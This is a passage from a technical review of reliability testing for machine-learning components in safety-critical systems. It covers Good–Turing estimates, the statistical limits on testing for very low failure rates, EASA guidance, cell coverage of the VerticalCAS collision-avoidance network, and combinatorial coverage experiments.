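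Littlewood and Strigini point out that a small change in an ordinary program's input can change its output sharply, so a correct answer at 20 degrees proves nothing about the answer at 21. An engineer who tests a bridge with a heavy lorry learns something about all lighter ones, but software has no comparable measure of load. A trained network is usually smoother than a program full of branches, but its answer can still change when an image changes too little for a person to notice. To treat a correct answer on one input as evidence about similar inputs, we therefore need to know how sharply that particular network's output changes, and we can't learn this from any measure of its inputs.

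### Waiting for every cell to turn up

Suppose the tester does not choose the cells but drives around and waits for each of them to occur at least once. When all 128 are equally likely, the first input always reaches a new cell. Once the tester has seen 127 of them, only 1 input in 128 reaches the missing one, which takes 128 inputs on average. Adding up the average waits gives

128 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/128) ≈ 695 inputs.

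On the test track, the common cell turns up almost at once, but each of the other 127 occurs only once in 1,270 inputs. The average wait for the full set is about

1,270 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/127) ≈ 6,890 inputs.

So the profile with the lower entropy takes ten times as long to cover. If the common cell had a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the entropy would drop to 0.15 bits and the number of inputs needed to cover every cell would rise to about 68,900. Low entropy speeds up coverage only when it comes from removing cells. For example, a domain with four equally likely cells has 2 bits of entropy, and a tester covers it in about eight inputs.

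Whether full coverage is worth the wait depends on the claim being made. Zhao and colleagues point out that even full coverage leaves the failure rate unknown, and they warn against judging tests by how many faults they uncover. In large IBM systems, many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third, while Zhao and colleagues put it at over 60%. A tester who searches rare cells may find many of these faults, but fixing them would hardly change the failure rate. Random testing tends to find the faults that users will meet first.

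A tester who stops early can still estimate what is missing. During the Second World War, Alan Turing worked out a method for this while breaking the Enigma cipher, and his colleague I. J. Good developed it. The Good–Turing estimate is

probability that the next input falls in an unseen cell ≈ (number of cells seen exactly once) / (number of inputs so far)

The tester nearly missed the cells that were seen only once. If many inputs are alone in their cells, there are probably many more cells like these that the tester has not yet seen.

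After 300 random inputs from the even profile, the tester can expect about 29 cells to have occurred exactly once. The estimate is 29/300, or just under 10%, and the true figure averages 9.5%. On the test track, the expected number is about 24 and the estimate is 8%. The two estimates are close even though the tester misses about 12 cells in the first case and about 100 on the track, because the 100 cells are so rare that together they account for less of the vehicle's use than the 12 do.

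Böhme brought the method into software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats a test campaign like a biologist's search for new species. The method does not need the total number of cells, so it suits cases where nobody can list them in advance, and it could also be useful for prompts to a language model. The estimate varies from sample to sample. *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021) gives its worst-case mean squared error for a given number of samples and categories.

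*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also uses the estimate as an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes an error, provided that no error has appeared so far. An error would then count as a new species, so an error cannot be more likely than a new species. The actual probability of a new species is therefore a valid bound, but the estimate can fall below it. After 3,000 clean tests from the even profile, every cell will almost certainly have appeared at least twice, in which case no cell has been seen exactly once and the Good–Turing estimate is zero. The zero-failure bound from the same tests still allows a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because a cell in which the detector has answered 20 images correctly may contain others that it gets wrong. For a learned component, the estimate is a good guide to the chance of meeting unfamiliar conditions, but not to the chance of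 mistakes in familiar ones.

### Why entropy does not measure difficulty

Even where variety makes testing harder, entropy may not reflect the difficulty, because it also depends on how finely the inputs are divided. Splitting each cell of the obstacle detector in half added one bit, and a continuous input has no natural point at which to stop splitting. A temperature anywhere between 0 and 100 °C has an entropy of about 6.6 bits if the engineer records it to the nearest degree and 13.3 bits if to the nearest hundredth, yet a component that switches on the heating below 20 °C has the same job either way. With d continuous inputs, halving the width of every interval adds about d bits, so a finer division also exaggerates the difference between a component with many inputs and one with few.

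Noise has a similar effect. Suppose the last binary digit of each of the 921,600 values in a colour image is random noise from the sensor. This adds 921,600 bits of entropy to every image, compared with the 7 bits needed to say which of the 128 cells it belongs to. A scheme based on raw entropy would give a cheaper, noisier camera a much stricter grade, even though the situations on the road stayed the same. Heavy noise can hide an obstacle and cause failures, but the entropy is just as high when the noise is too faint to matter.

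The most serious problem is that difficulty depends on how the right answer varies with the input. Suppose a component receives 20 yes-or-no inputs, with every combination equally likely, and must report whether the number of "yes" values is odd. This task is a parity function, and its inputs have only 20 bits of entropy. Changing any one input reverses the answer, so a learner that copies the answer of the most similar known example will be wrong whenever the two differ in a single place. Looking at 19 of the 20 inputs does not help either, because the answer still depends on the last one. A program designed to find parity functions can find this one by solving equations, but a learner that improves its guess in small steps gets almost no sign that it is getting closer.

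A component might instead have 1,000 inputs, each a whole number from 0 to 255, and a right answer that depends only on whether one particular input exceeds some threshold. If all values are equally likely, the entropy is 8,000 bits, or 400 times that of the parity task. With 1,000 inputs, 256 thresholds and two directions, there are 512,000 possible rules. By the argument behind the zero-failure bound, a rule that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most 0.99ᴺ. With about 1,600 examples, the chance that any rule this bad fits them all is below 5%. A rule that fits is therefore very probably wrong on fewer than 1% of inputs, and a computer can check all 512,000 rules in moments.

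A tester needs the same 30,000 failure-free results to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for a component trained on either task. The parity network is more likely to fail the test, but a tester who relied on entropy would have worried more about the other component.

### Failure rates too low to test

Under the zero-failure bound, testing is practical for moderate reliability targets but not for very strict ones. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A computer that just met this target would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. Observing that failure would take more than a million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. An estimate requires at least one failure,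 and a statistically sound estimate would take even longer.

Their calculation also shows how much depends on the number of inputs per hour. They kept the target for the ten-hour mission and the test time of 0.1 seconds per input, and varied how often the system receives an input in use:

| Inputs in use | Expected test time |
| --- | --- |
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
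| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

The developer cannot choose the rate for a given system, and a slow system usually takes longer to process each input, so Butler and Finelli consider the lower rows optimistic. The range is still very wide, and the variety of the inputs does not affect it. For example, a vision network that processes ten images a second is in the top row even if it monitors a single pump.

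They also looked at whether developers could reach the target sooner by fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total time on test was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures the ratio was 70.

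Littlewood and Strigini express the problem in terms of belief. An observer who starts with no opinion, and sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, should give it a probability of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failure. For t = t₀ this is one half, so a thousand clean hours give even odds of a thousand more. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour and arrive at about 115,000 years of testing. The 95% standard would take three times as long.

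Aircraft do get certified, because engineers examine the design before testing and become confident that it contains few faults or none. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that with 95% prior confidence in the absence of faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n failure-free hours likely. A manufacturer can then begin with a small fleet. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough to start, and each year's record supports the next year's flying. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) makes such predictions more cautious by working out the worst case over a collection of possible prior beliefs.

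Learned components get little of this benefit. Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody can currently understand a trained network well enough to be confident that it has no faults, and they recommend surrounding it with simpler systems that can be assured. Their position would weaken if researchers could explain how a network works in enough detail for a safety argument.

A complexity rating could affect this calculation only through the prior belief. Simple inputs may be a reason to expect fewer faults before testing begins, but that expectation has to come from a record of past projects. For a development method that has met its target in all n previous projects, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success in the next project as (n + 1)/(n + 2), again starting from no opinion. If ten components with low-entropy inputs had all met a target of 10⁻⁹, which nobody could have confirmed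 by testing, the eleventh would still have about an 8% chance of missing it.

These limits have been known for decades, and standards deal with them awkwardly. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4 while also recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate failure rates that low.

### Weighting cells by how often they occur

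Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use cells in a way that avoids the main weakness of entropy. Their model includes how often the component fails in each cell as well as how often the cell occurs:

failure rate = Σ (probability of cell i) × (failure rate within cell i)

On the test track, this formula can distinguish a detector that fails only in the common cell from one that fails only in a rare cell, but entropy cannot.

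The cells are much smaller than a category like "cyclist in fog at dusk". Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that, in real image collections, pictures of different kinds of object are always some minimum distance apart in pixel values. If a cell is smaller than this distance, all inputs in it should have the same right answer. The engineer can then take one labelled image, make many slightly altered copies and count how many the network gets wrong. Kernel density estimation, a statistical method, supplies the other half of the formula by smoothing the collected data into an approximate profile.

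They first tried this on a challenge from Siemens Mobility that is similar to Braband and Schäbe's. It uses points of two classes in a square. Two further sets of artificial points represented sparse and dense data.

| Data | Cells | Error on test set | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Siemens challenge | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
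| Dense points | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens challenge, the weighted figure is higher than the plain average because points are most common near the border between the classes, where the network makes most of its mistakes. Ignoring the profile would have understated the failure rate by more than a third.

The gap between the weighted figure and the test error is harder to accept. If the test points follow the profile, as the method assumes, their error rate is itself an estimate of the failure rate, and in the Siemens challenge it is almost four times the weighted figure. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' robustness to small changes. A more worrying explanation is that the method takes the network's own majority answer as correct in cells with no labelled data, so it counts a cell where the network is always wrong as one where it is always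 right. The figures fit this explanation, since the gap is nearly tenfold for the sparse points, where most cells are probably empty, and only 1.5-fold for the dense ones. Dong and colleagues concede that trusting the majority answer is a strong assumption if the network performs very badly in some regions.

The exponential growth returns with images. For CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each, the researchers used cells of width 0.1. Counted in the same way as the squares, that makes 10 to the power 3,072 cells. Testing one cell took 6.74 seconds, so they gave up on covering the space. Instead, they used a second network to compress each image to 16 numbers, estimated the profile from those numbers, and tested only a random sample of cells around images they already had. They did the same for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 8 numbers.

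With these changes, the method still ranked some networks in the opposite order from ordinary accuracy. For CIFAR10, the researchers trained one network normally and another on deliberately altered images to make it more robust. The robust network had nearly twice the test error (16.3% against 8.5%), but its estimated failure rate was lower once they counted small disturbances. On a wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, the same training cut the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the estimates suggested that this could harm overall reliability. The researchers also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and other equipment.

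For high-dimensional inputs, the model is thus a form of random sampling again, and its precision depends more on the number of sampled cells than on the size of the space. The model also leaves out two sources of uncertainty, the error in the estimated profile and the error in each cell's failure rate, assuming both are small compared with the sampling error. Dong and colleagues list learning the profile from sparse data as an open problem. Every sampled cell lies around an image already collected, so the estimate does not account for a road condition missing from the collection, however often the vehicle will encounter it.

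## Covering the operating domain of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Aviation regulators want developers to look for operating conditions that are missing from their data. This is easiest when a network has only a few numerical inputs, because an engineer can then list every cell and see which ones contain no data. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center did this for a network that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

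### What the European regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper lists numbered objectives, most with "anticipated means of compliance", the kinds of evidence EASA expects to accept. Two objectives deal with coverage at the end of development. Under DM-08, the developer confirms that the operating domain and the datasets are appropriate. The evidence includes showing that the test data cover the whole operating domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Under LM-16, the developer confirms that testing of the trained model is finished. This requires performance results for all pairs of operating-domain parameters, and a check across the whole domain that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not disrupt the output.

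A dataset is complete if it covers every part of the operating domain, and representative if it contains each condition in the same proportion as in operation. One test set can rarely be both. For example, a representative set of 30,000 tests will probably not contain a condition that makes up one input in a million. Including even one such test to make the set complete would overrepresent the condition by a factor of about 33.

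EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the input space into hypercubes (cells with one dimension per parameter) and counting the data points in each. It doesn't say how small the cells should be or how many points each needs. It expects developers to combine several methods with a good deal of expert judgement, because they seldom have reliable information about how often each condition occurs.

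In the same guidance, EASA thinks developers could use entropy to find regions so complex that the dataset probably under-represents them, but it warns that the result depends on which elements the entropy is calculated from. EASA does not propose using entropy to set an assurance level. In a paper for the aviation authorities of Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says that assurance effort should match the safety risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. In effect, when inputs are varied, the developer has more evidence to collect at the same assurance level, which is close to Braband and Schäbe's position on railways.

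EASA is still turning its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet responded to them in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual branches of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with little or no human intervention.

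The industry standard for developing such systems is late as well. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Developers therefore have objectives but, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out, no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them.

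### From 55 million cells to 76,416

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a procedure for demonstrating completeness and try it on VerticalCAS. This is a collision-avoidance system under development as a successor to the widely used TCAS II. It chooses its advice from five variables, and the researchers divided each into ranges, or bins:

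| Variable | Values | Bins | Width of a bin | Bins kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft (the intruder) | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 30 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 200 ft/min | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 1 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possible values | 9 | one value | 1 |

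Multiplying the bins gives 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells. If LM-16's requirement on pairs means every pair of bins from two different variables, there are only 19,280 pairs to cover. Covering them takes at least 6,000 tests, since altitude and time alone form 6,000 pairs.

The procedure starts with parameter grouping, in which engineers merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. VerticalCAS has so few variables that the researchers skipped this step. Next, in dependency analysis, engineers identify which relationships between parameters follow from physics and which they have to estimate from data. A physical relationship can make a combination impossible, while a statistical estimate can only show that it is rare. A strict completeness requirement includes rare combinations, so engineers may drop them only if the certification authority agrees.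 In VerticalCAS, both of the main relationships follow from the motion of the aircraft.

The largest reduction came instead from giving two variables a single bin each. The researchers put all nine previous advisories into one bin, on the grounds that this variable keeps the advice consistent from one moment to the next and does not describe the geometry of the encounter. They did the same for the intruder's vertical speed because the intruder flies level in all their scenarios. That leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 cells, 1/288 of the original number.

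Two physical constraints then reduce this further. The first uses the fact that an aircraft can change altitude only so fast. The researchers count a vertical gap of 100 ft as the threshold for a near mid-air collision, and their aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 ft/min, or about 53 ft per second. With the intruder flying level, a conflict is possible only if the present gap is at most

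100 ft + 53.3 ft/s × (seconds to closest approach)

With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 ft, so it removes a cell with the intruder 1,000 ft above. With about 26 seconds left, the limit reaches 1,500 ft, and with more time than that it removes nothing. The second constraint removes encounters in which the two aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when one's own aircraft is below the intruder and descending.

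Together, the constraints leave 76,416 cells. The "roughly 60%" reduction that Stefani and colleagues report is the drop from 192,000 cells to 76,416, which is 60.2%. Measured from the full set of five variables, the reduction is 99.86%. Merging the bins of two variables divided the number of cells by 288, and the physical constraints then divided it by 2.5.

If all cells are equally likely, the operating domain has an entropy of 25.7 bits with five variables, 17.6 bits with three and 16.2 bits after the constraints. The engineers' decisions removed 9.5 bits without any change to the network or the traffic, so these decisions affect any grade based on entropy.

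### Judgements behind the smaller number

According to Stefani and colleagues, the procedure removes a combination only if it is provably infeasible or non-critical. The altitude limit comes close to this standard because it allows for the worst case, in which one's own aircraft heads for the intruder at full vertical speed. The constraint on diverging aircraft does not allow for that case. Suppose one's own aircraft is 300 ft below the intruder and descending gently, with 20 seconds left. The procedure removes this combination because the gap is growing. But if the network wrongly advises a climb, the aircraft has to gain only 200 ft to reach the 100 ft threshold, which takes about four seconds at full climbing speed. A tester would surely want to know whether the network gives that advice.

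Half of all combinations of altitude and vertical speed are diverging. Without the second constraint, which excludes them, there would be twice as many cells to cover (152,832), a reduction of 20% from 192,000 instead of 60%.

Merging variables also hides differences between inputs. The previous advisory is an input to the system, so tests can cover a cell and still miss a fault that appears only after a particular advisory. Separating the nine advisory values would raise the total to 687,744 cells. The stated operating domain also includes intruders that climb or descend at up to 3,200 ft/min, but even tests that covered all 76,416 cells would involve only level intruders. A manufacturer could restrict the stated domain to level intruders, but pilots cannot choose which aircraft they meet. If both aircraft can manoeuvre, the gap can close twice as fast, and the altitude limit stops removing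 cells at 13 seconds instead of 26.

Choosing the bin widths also takes judgement. Under the procedure, engineers make bins narrower where a parameter has more influence on safety. The researchers chose 30 ft because it is slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and they used a constant bin width for each variable. They acknowledge that finer bins might be justified for time to closest approach where the crew still has time to react, since advice in the last fraction of a second is of little use. Halving the bin widths of all three remaining variables would produce about 611,000 cells. Wider bins produce fewer cells and can never lower the coverage of a given dataset; with only one bin per variable, a single logged state would give full coverage.

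### What 1.97 million logged states covered

Stefani and colleagues require at least one data point from an executed scenario in every remaining cell, which means a coverage of exactly 1. This is stricter than EASA's "necessary level", which is open to interpretation.

For data, the researchers pooled 1.97 million states from simulations they had run for earlier work:

| Set of cells | Cells | Covered | Coverage |
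| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three variables, no constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Three variables, both constraints | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The simulations left 185,545 of the 192,000 cells empty because the aircraft kept passing through similar states, not because there was too little data. Drawing 1.97 million states uniformly at random across the cells would have left only about seven empty. Each covered cell contains about 305 logged states on average. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage, since nobody had designed the original scenarios to fill the domain.

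More surprisingly, coverage fell when the constraints removed the supposedly irrelevant cells. The constraints removed 4,454 of the 6,455 covered cells, so more than two thirds of them were in states that the researchers consider unreachable or harmless. A developer who looked only at the number of logged states, or even at raw coverage, would not have noticed this.

The most useful output is the list of the 74,415 cells that are still empty. Engineers can convert each one back into an altitude, a vertical speed and a time, simulate an encounter that passes through it, and repeat the analysis until none are empty. Stefani and colleagues describe this loop but did not run it to completion, so they have not shown how many new encounters full coverage would take. The number could be much smaller than 74,415 because one encounter passes through many cells, but some cells may be hard to reach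 from any realistic starting position.

The number of cells is hardly an obstacle for a network this small if engineers can feed it states directly. At 1,000 states a second, a computer would get through the 76,416 cells in about 76 seconds and the original 55 million in about 15 hours. Full simulations take longer, and in either case the tester must be able to tell whether each piece of advice is right.

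VerticalCAS is a favourable case because its inputs are numerical and its equations of motion are simple. Stefani and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and did not need grouping or the statistical modelling of dependencies, the steps meant for larger domains. Five more parameters with ten bins each would multiply the 76,416 cells by 100,000, to 7.6 billion. The procedure also requires parameters with a natural order. It can turn times of day into levels of light, but it cannot handle the eight classes of obstacle in the vehicle example.

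### What a covered cell says about failure

Coverage does not depend on what the network advised, so an encounter that ended in a collision would cover its cells just as well as one that ended safely. The study reports no error rates for the 2,001 covered cells or any others, so it provides no evidence on whether a network fails less often where the data are dense.

Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They cite a model by the software engineer Jeffrey Voas, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part of the program, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a cell satisfies only the first of these conditions.

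Checking one answer per cell would add little. By the zero-failure bound, a single correct answer to a random input from a cell shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate in that cell is below 95%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 correct answers per cell, or 22.8 million for all 76,416 cells. Engineers need fewer tests if they can prove that the network's advice is right throughout a cell. EASA considers formal methods promising for testing robustness, but says that at present they seem to work only for local evaluations. A cell 30 ft high and one second long is fairly local, so such proofs might suit VerticalCAS better than they suit a camera network.

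EASA also asks developers for a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use. One classical version is

gap < √[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where N is the number of independent training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit. If d were 100,000 and a developer had 1.97 million independent examples, the bound with δ = 0.05 would be 43 percentage points. A network with no errors in training could then still be wrong on 43% of inputs in use. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data. It regards complete and representative data as a precondition for deriving a bound, but they do not make a loose bound tight.

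### Counting examples, recorded conditions and probabilities

EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had already tried a completeness check in their ForMuLA project, whose 2023 report Stefani and colleagues describe. That check also divides the operating domain into parts, but it requires enough examples in each part, which is a better basis for estimating performance than a single example. The demonstration crossed only two categorical parameters, mission pattern and operating environment, and the assessors judged the result by looking at a plot.

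ForMuLA supports the check with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal slices and draws one value from each. In VerticalCAS, 100 samples would cover all 100 altitude bins but at most 100 of the 192,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues therefore object that sampling gives coverage only in expectation. This objection matters if EASA wants every cell filled, but much less if the developer is estimating an overall failure rate.

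Another approach is to let the data define the operating domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, place a bell-shaped curve around each recorded state, so that the state itself scores 1 and points further away score less. They combine the scores of all the recorded states as

combined score = 1 − (1 − score 1) × (1 − score 2) × …

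A point that scores 0.6 from one recorded state and 0.5 from another gets a combined score of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If this score exceeds a threshold, the point belongs to the operating domain. The researchers can choose the threshold so that it wrongly excludes about 10% of held-out recorded states.

They built such a domain from 622,110 recorded VerticalCAS states and tested it on a million new points, whose correct classification they knew from the specified ranges. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the true domain, compared with 79% if it had accepted every point. At the threshold for 10% wrong exclusions, however, it accepted only 59% of the points inside the true domain, and only 46% for the horizontal counterpart of VerticalCAS. The threshold keeps nine in ten states that resemble the recorded ones, but the recordings don't cover large parts of the true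 domain. Half the test points were small variations on recorded states, which the method should accept easily, so it probably recovers an even smaller share of the whole domain.

Deriving the domain this way also makes coverage partly circular. Most cells with no logged data would fall outside the domain, so coverage would rise without any new tests. This is legitimate if the operator keeps the system out of the excluded conditions, and Christensen and colleagues propose using the score as a monitor that warns when conditions become unfamiliar. Such a warning is of limited help in collision avoidance, because the unfamiliar encounter has already begun. They also caution that the method identifies where data are dense, not whether operation there is safe. A dangerous condition in the recordings becomes part of the domain unless someone labels it as excluded. Their accuracy figures measure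 how well one description of the domain matches another, not how often the network gives wrong advisories.

Neither coverage nor a data-derived boundary measures how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why this matters with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both have covered the two cells, cats and dogs, completely, with at least 100 examples in each. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this by reweighting the results to match that ratio.

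The numbers are hypothetical, but a developer could use Dong and colleagues' formula to reweight results for VerticalCAS in the same way after filling every cell. That would satisfy both halves of DM-08, but someone would have to run many tests per cell and establish a profile.

Wiesbrock proposes a more manageable way to write down the profile, using automatic train operation as the example. The modeller specifies how often each condition occurs by itself and describes the main dependencies as functions, for instance that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm completes the rest, which avoids a full table of probabilities for every combination of weather, season, track and signal that would be impossible to maintain. Testers can then draw representative test cases from the result and calculate how many they need for a given quality target.

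The separate frequencies are much easier to find than the joint ones, but they don't determine the joint ones. If fog and dusk each account for 10% of a vehicle's operating time, fog at dusk could account for anywhere from 0% to 10% of it, and accounts for 1% if the two are independent. The predicted failure rate of a detector that always fails in fog at dusk therefore depends on how the modeller describes the dependency between fog and dusk.

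## Experiments on combinations of conditions missing from the data

A dataset can contain thousands of images in fog and thousands at dusk but none in fog at dusk. Software testers measure such gaps with *t-way combinatorial coverage*. They pick a number t, list every set of t attributes, and calculate what share of the possible value combinations appears in the data at least once. Since about 2020, researchers, mostly at Virginia Tech and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), have tested whether these gaps predict where a learned component will make errors. Their experiments recorded the errors as well as the gaps, whereas the cell counts for the collision-avoidance network did not include errors.

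### Counting pairs instead of cells

Four yes-or-no attributes, such as fog, dusk, rain and the presence of a cyclist, have 24 pairwise combinations and 16 full cells, as in Kuhn's example. Covering all the pairs takes fewer images than covering all the cells, because each image covers six pairs but only one cell. Five images are enough for the pairs: one with none of the four conditions, and four that each lack exactly one.

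In general, k attributes with v values each have

k(k − 1)/2 × v² pairwise combinations and vᵏ cells.

With yes-or-no attributes, the cells overtake the pairs once there are six attributes:

| Attributes | Pairwise combinations | Cells | Fewest images that cover every pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 5 |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 6 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 6 |
| 10 | 180 | 1,024 | 6 |
| 20 | 760 | 1,048,576 | 8 |

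Eight well-chosen images can cover every pair of values of 20 binary attributes and still leave out more than a million combinations of all 20. A missing pair is a large gap, however, because a quarter of those combinations contain it.

Covering larger combinations takes more tests. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values. It has 10²⁰ possible settings and 48.45 million four-way combinations. Each test contains 4,845 of those combinations, so covering them all would take at least 10,000 tests. They estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

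### How many conditions a software failure needs

Testing small combinations of conditions is enough only if each failure depends on few conditions. A microwave oven that fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes has a two-condition fault, and testing all pairs would expose it. Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared the result with earlier studies. In recalled medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have found 97% of the faults, and the most complex fault involved four conditions. In an early web browser and web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and no failure involved more than six.

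NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the interaction rule, and recommends testing all four-way to six-way combinations when exhaustive testing is impossible. But the records behind the rule are incomplete. Only 109 of the 342 device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff's *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* suggests that the bugs that are hardest to reproduce involve more factors. People are probably also least likely to describe those bugs fully, so the records may understate how many conditions failures need. Another NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

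Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, explain the interaction rule with a model that starts from how many conditions programmers put into the branches of their code. A neural network has hardly any such branches, and its answer can depend on thousands of pixels at once. This is a further reason not to expect the rule to hold for raw inputs, though it may still hold for the conditions people use to describe a scene. Kuhn mentions an accident that involved two such conditions, in which a camera missed a white truck against a bright sky.

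*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) gives some experimental support for the importance of pairs. Compared with random pairings, one pairing of object and background lowered the estimated accuracy of every classifier that passed a check on the composite images, on two sets of images. Classifiers trained only on ImageNet-1k, a standard photograph collection, lost more accuracy than classifiers with additional training data, by 2.5 percentage points on the second set and 4.2 on a third. We would expect this if missing combinations cause errors, but the classifiers with more data may also differ in other ways.

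These experiments don't establish how many conditions a typical failure needs. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, knew of nobody who had used combinatorial methods to locate faults in AI systems, so there is no counterpart to the NASA and medical-device counts of conditions per failure.

In ordinary software, testing a combination of conditions once is usually enough to reveal a fault. With a machine-learning component, the combination may also have to appear in the training data, often enough for the model to learn from it. Most of the experiments measure this coverage of the training data.

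### Aircraft in Southern and Northern California

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced *set-difference combinatorial coverage*, which compares one dataset with another instead of with everything possible:

gap = (combinations in the new data that are missing from the training data) / (combinations in the new data)

A gap of 0 means the training data contain every combination in the new data, and a gap of 1 means they contain none of them. Impossible combinations do not affect the result because they appear in neither dataset.

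*Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier that decides whether a satellite image contains an aircraft, using 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. It described each image by 12 attributes, the mean and variance of its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness values. It divided each attribute into three ranges and paired each range with the label "aircraft" or "no aircraft", which gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. The Southern images contained 60 of these and the Northern images 67, with 59 in common. For a classifier moved from south to north, 8 of the 67 combinations (12%) were therefore missing from the original region's images, compared with 1 of 60 (2%) for one moved from north to south.

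A convolutional network trained on the Southern images classified 93% of the Northern images correctly, short of the 98% target. A model trained on the smaller Northern set lost no accuracy when tested on the Southern images. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues conclude that the gap in combinations of conditions could have predicted this surprising result.

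One pair of regions is weak evidence for that conclusion. The larger gap coincided with the loss of accuracy, but a measure unrelated to accuracy would have matched half the time. Each "pair" also consists of one image attribute and the label, so the pairs show whether the Southern data included aircraft in dark images, for example, but not whether two image conditions occurred together. Counting the pairs also requires labels for the Northern images, and an engineer who has those labels could measure the classifier's accuracy directly.

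The researchers also used the gaps to choose new training data. They found 146 Northern images with five-way combinations, including the label, that were missing from the South, and added them to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining Northern images rose to 96%, compared with 95% after adding 146 random images. When the combinations didn't have to include the label, they found 157 images, and accuracy was 97%, compared with 95% for random images.

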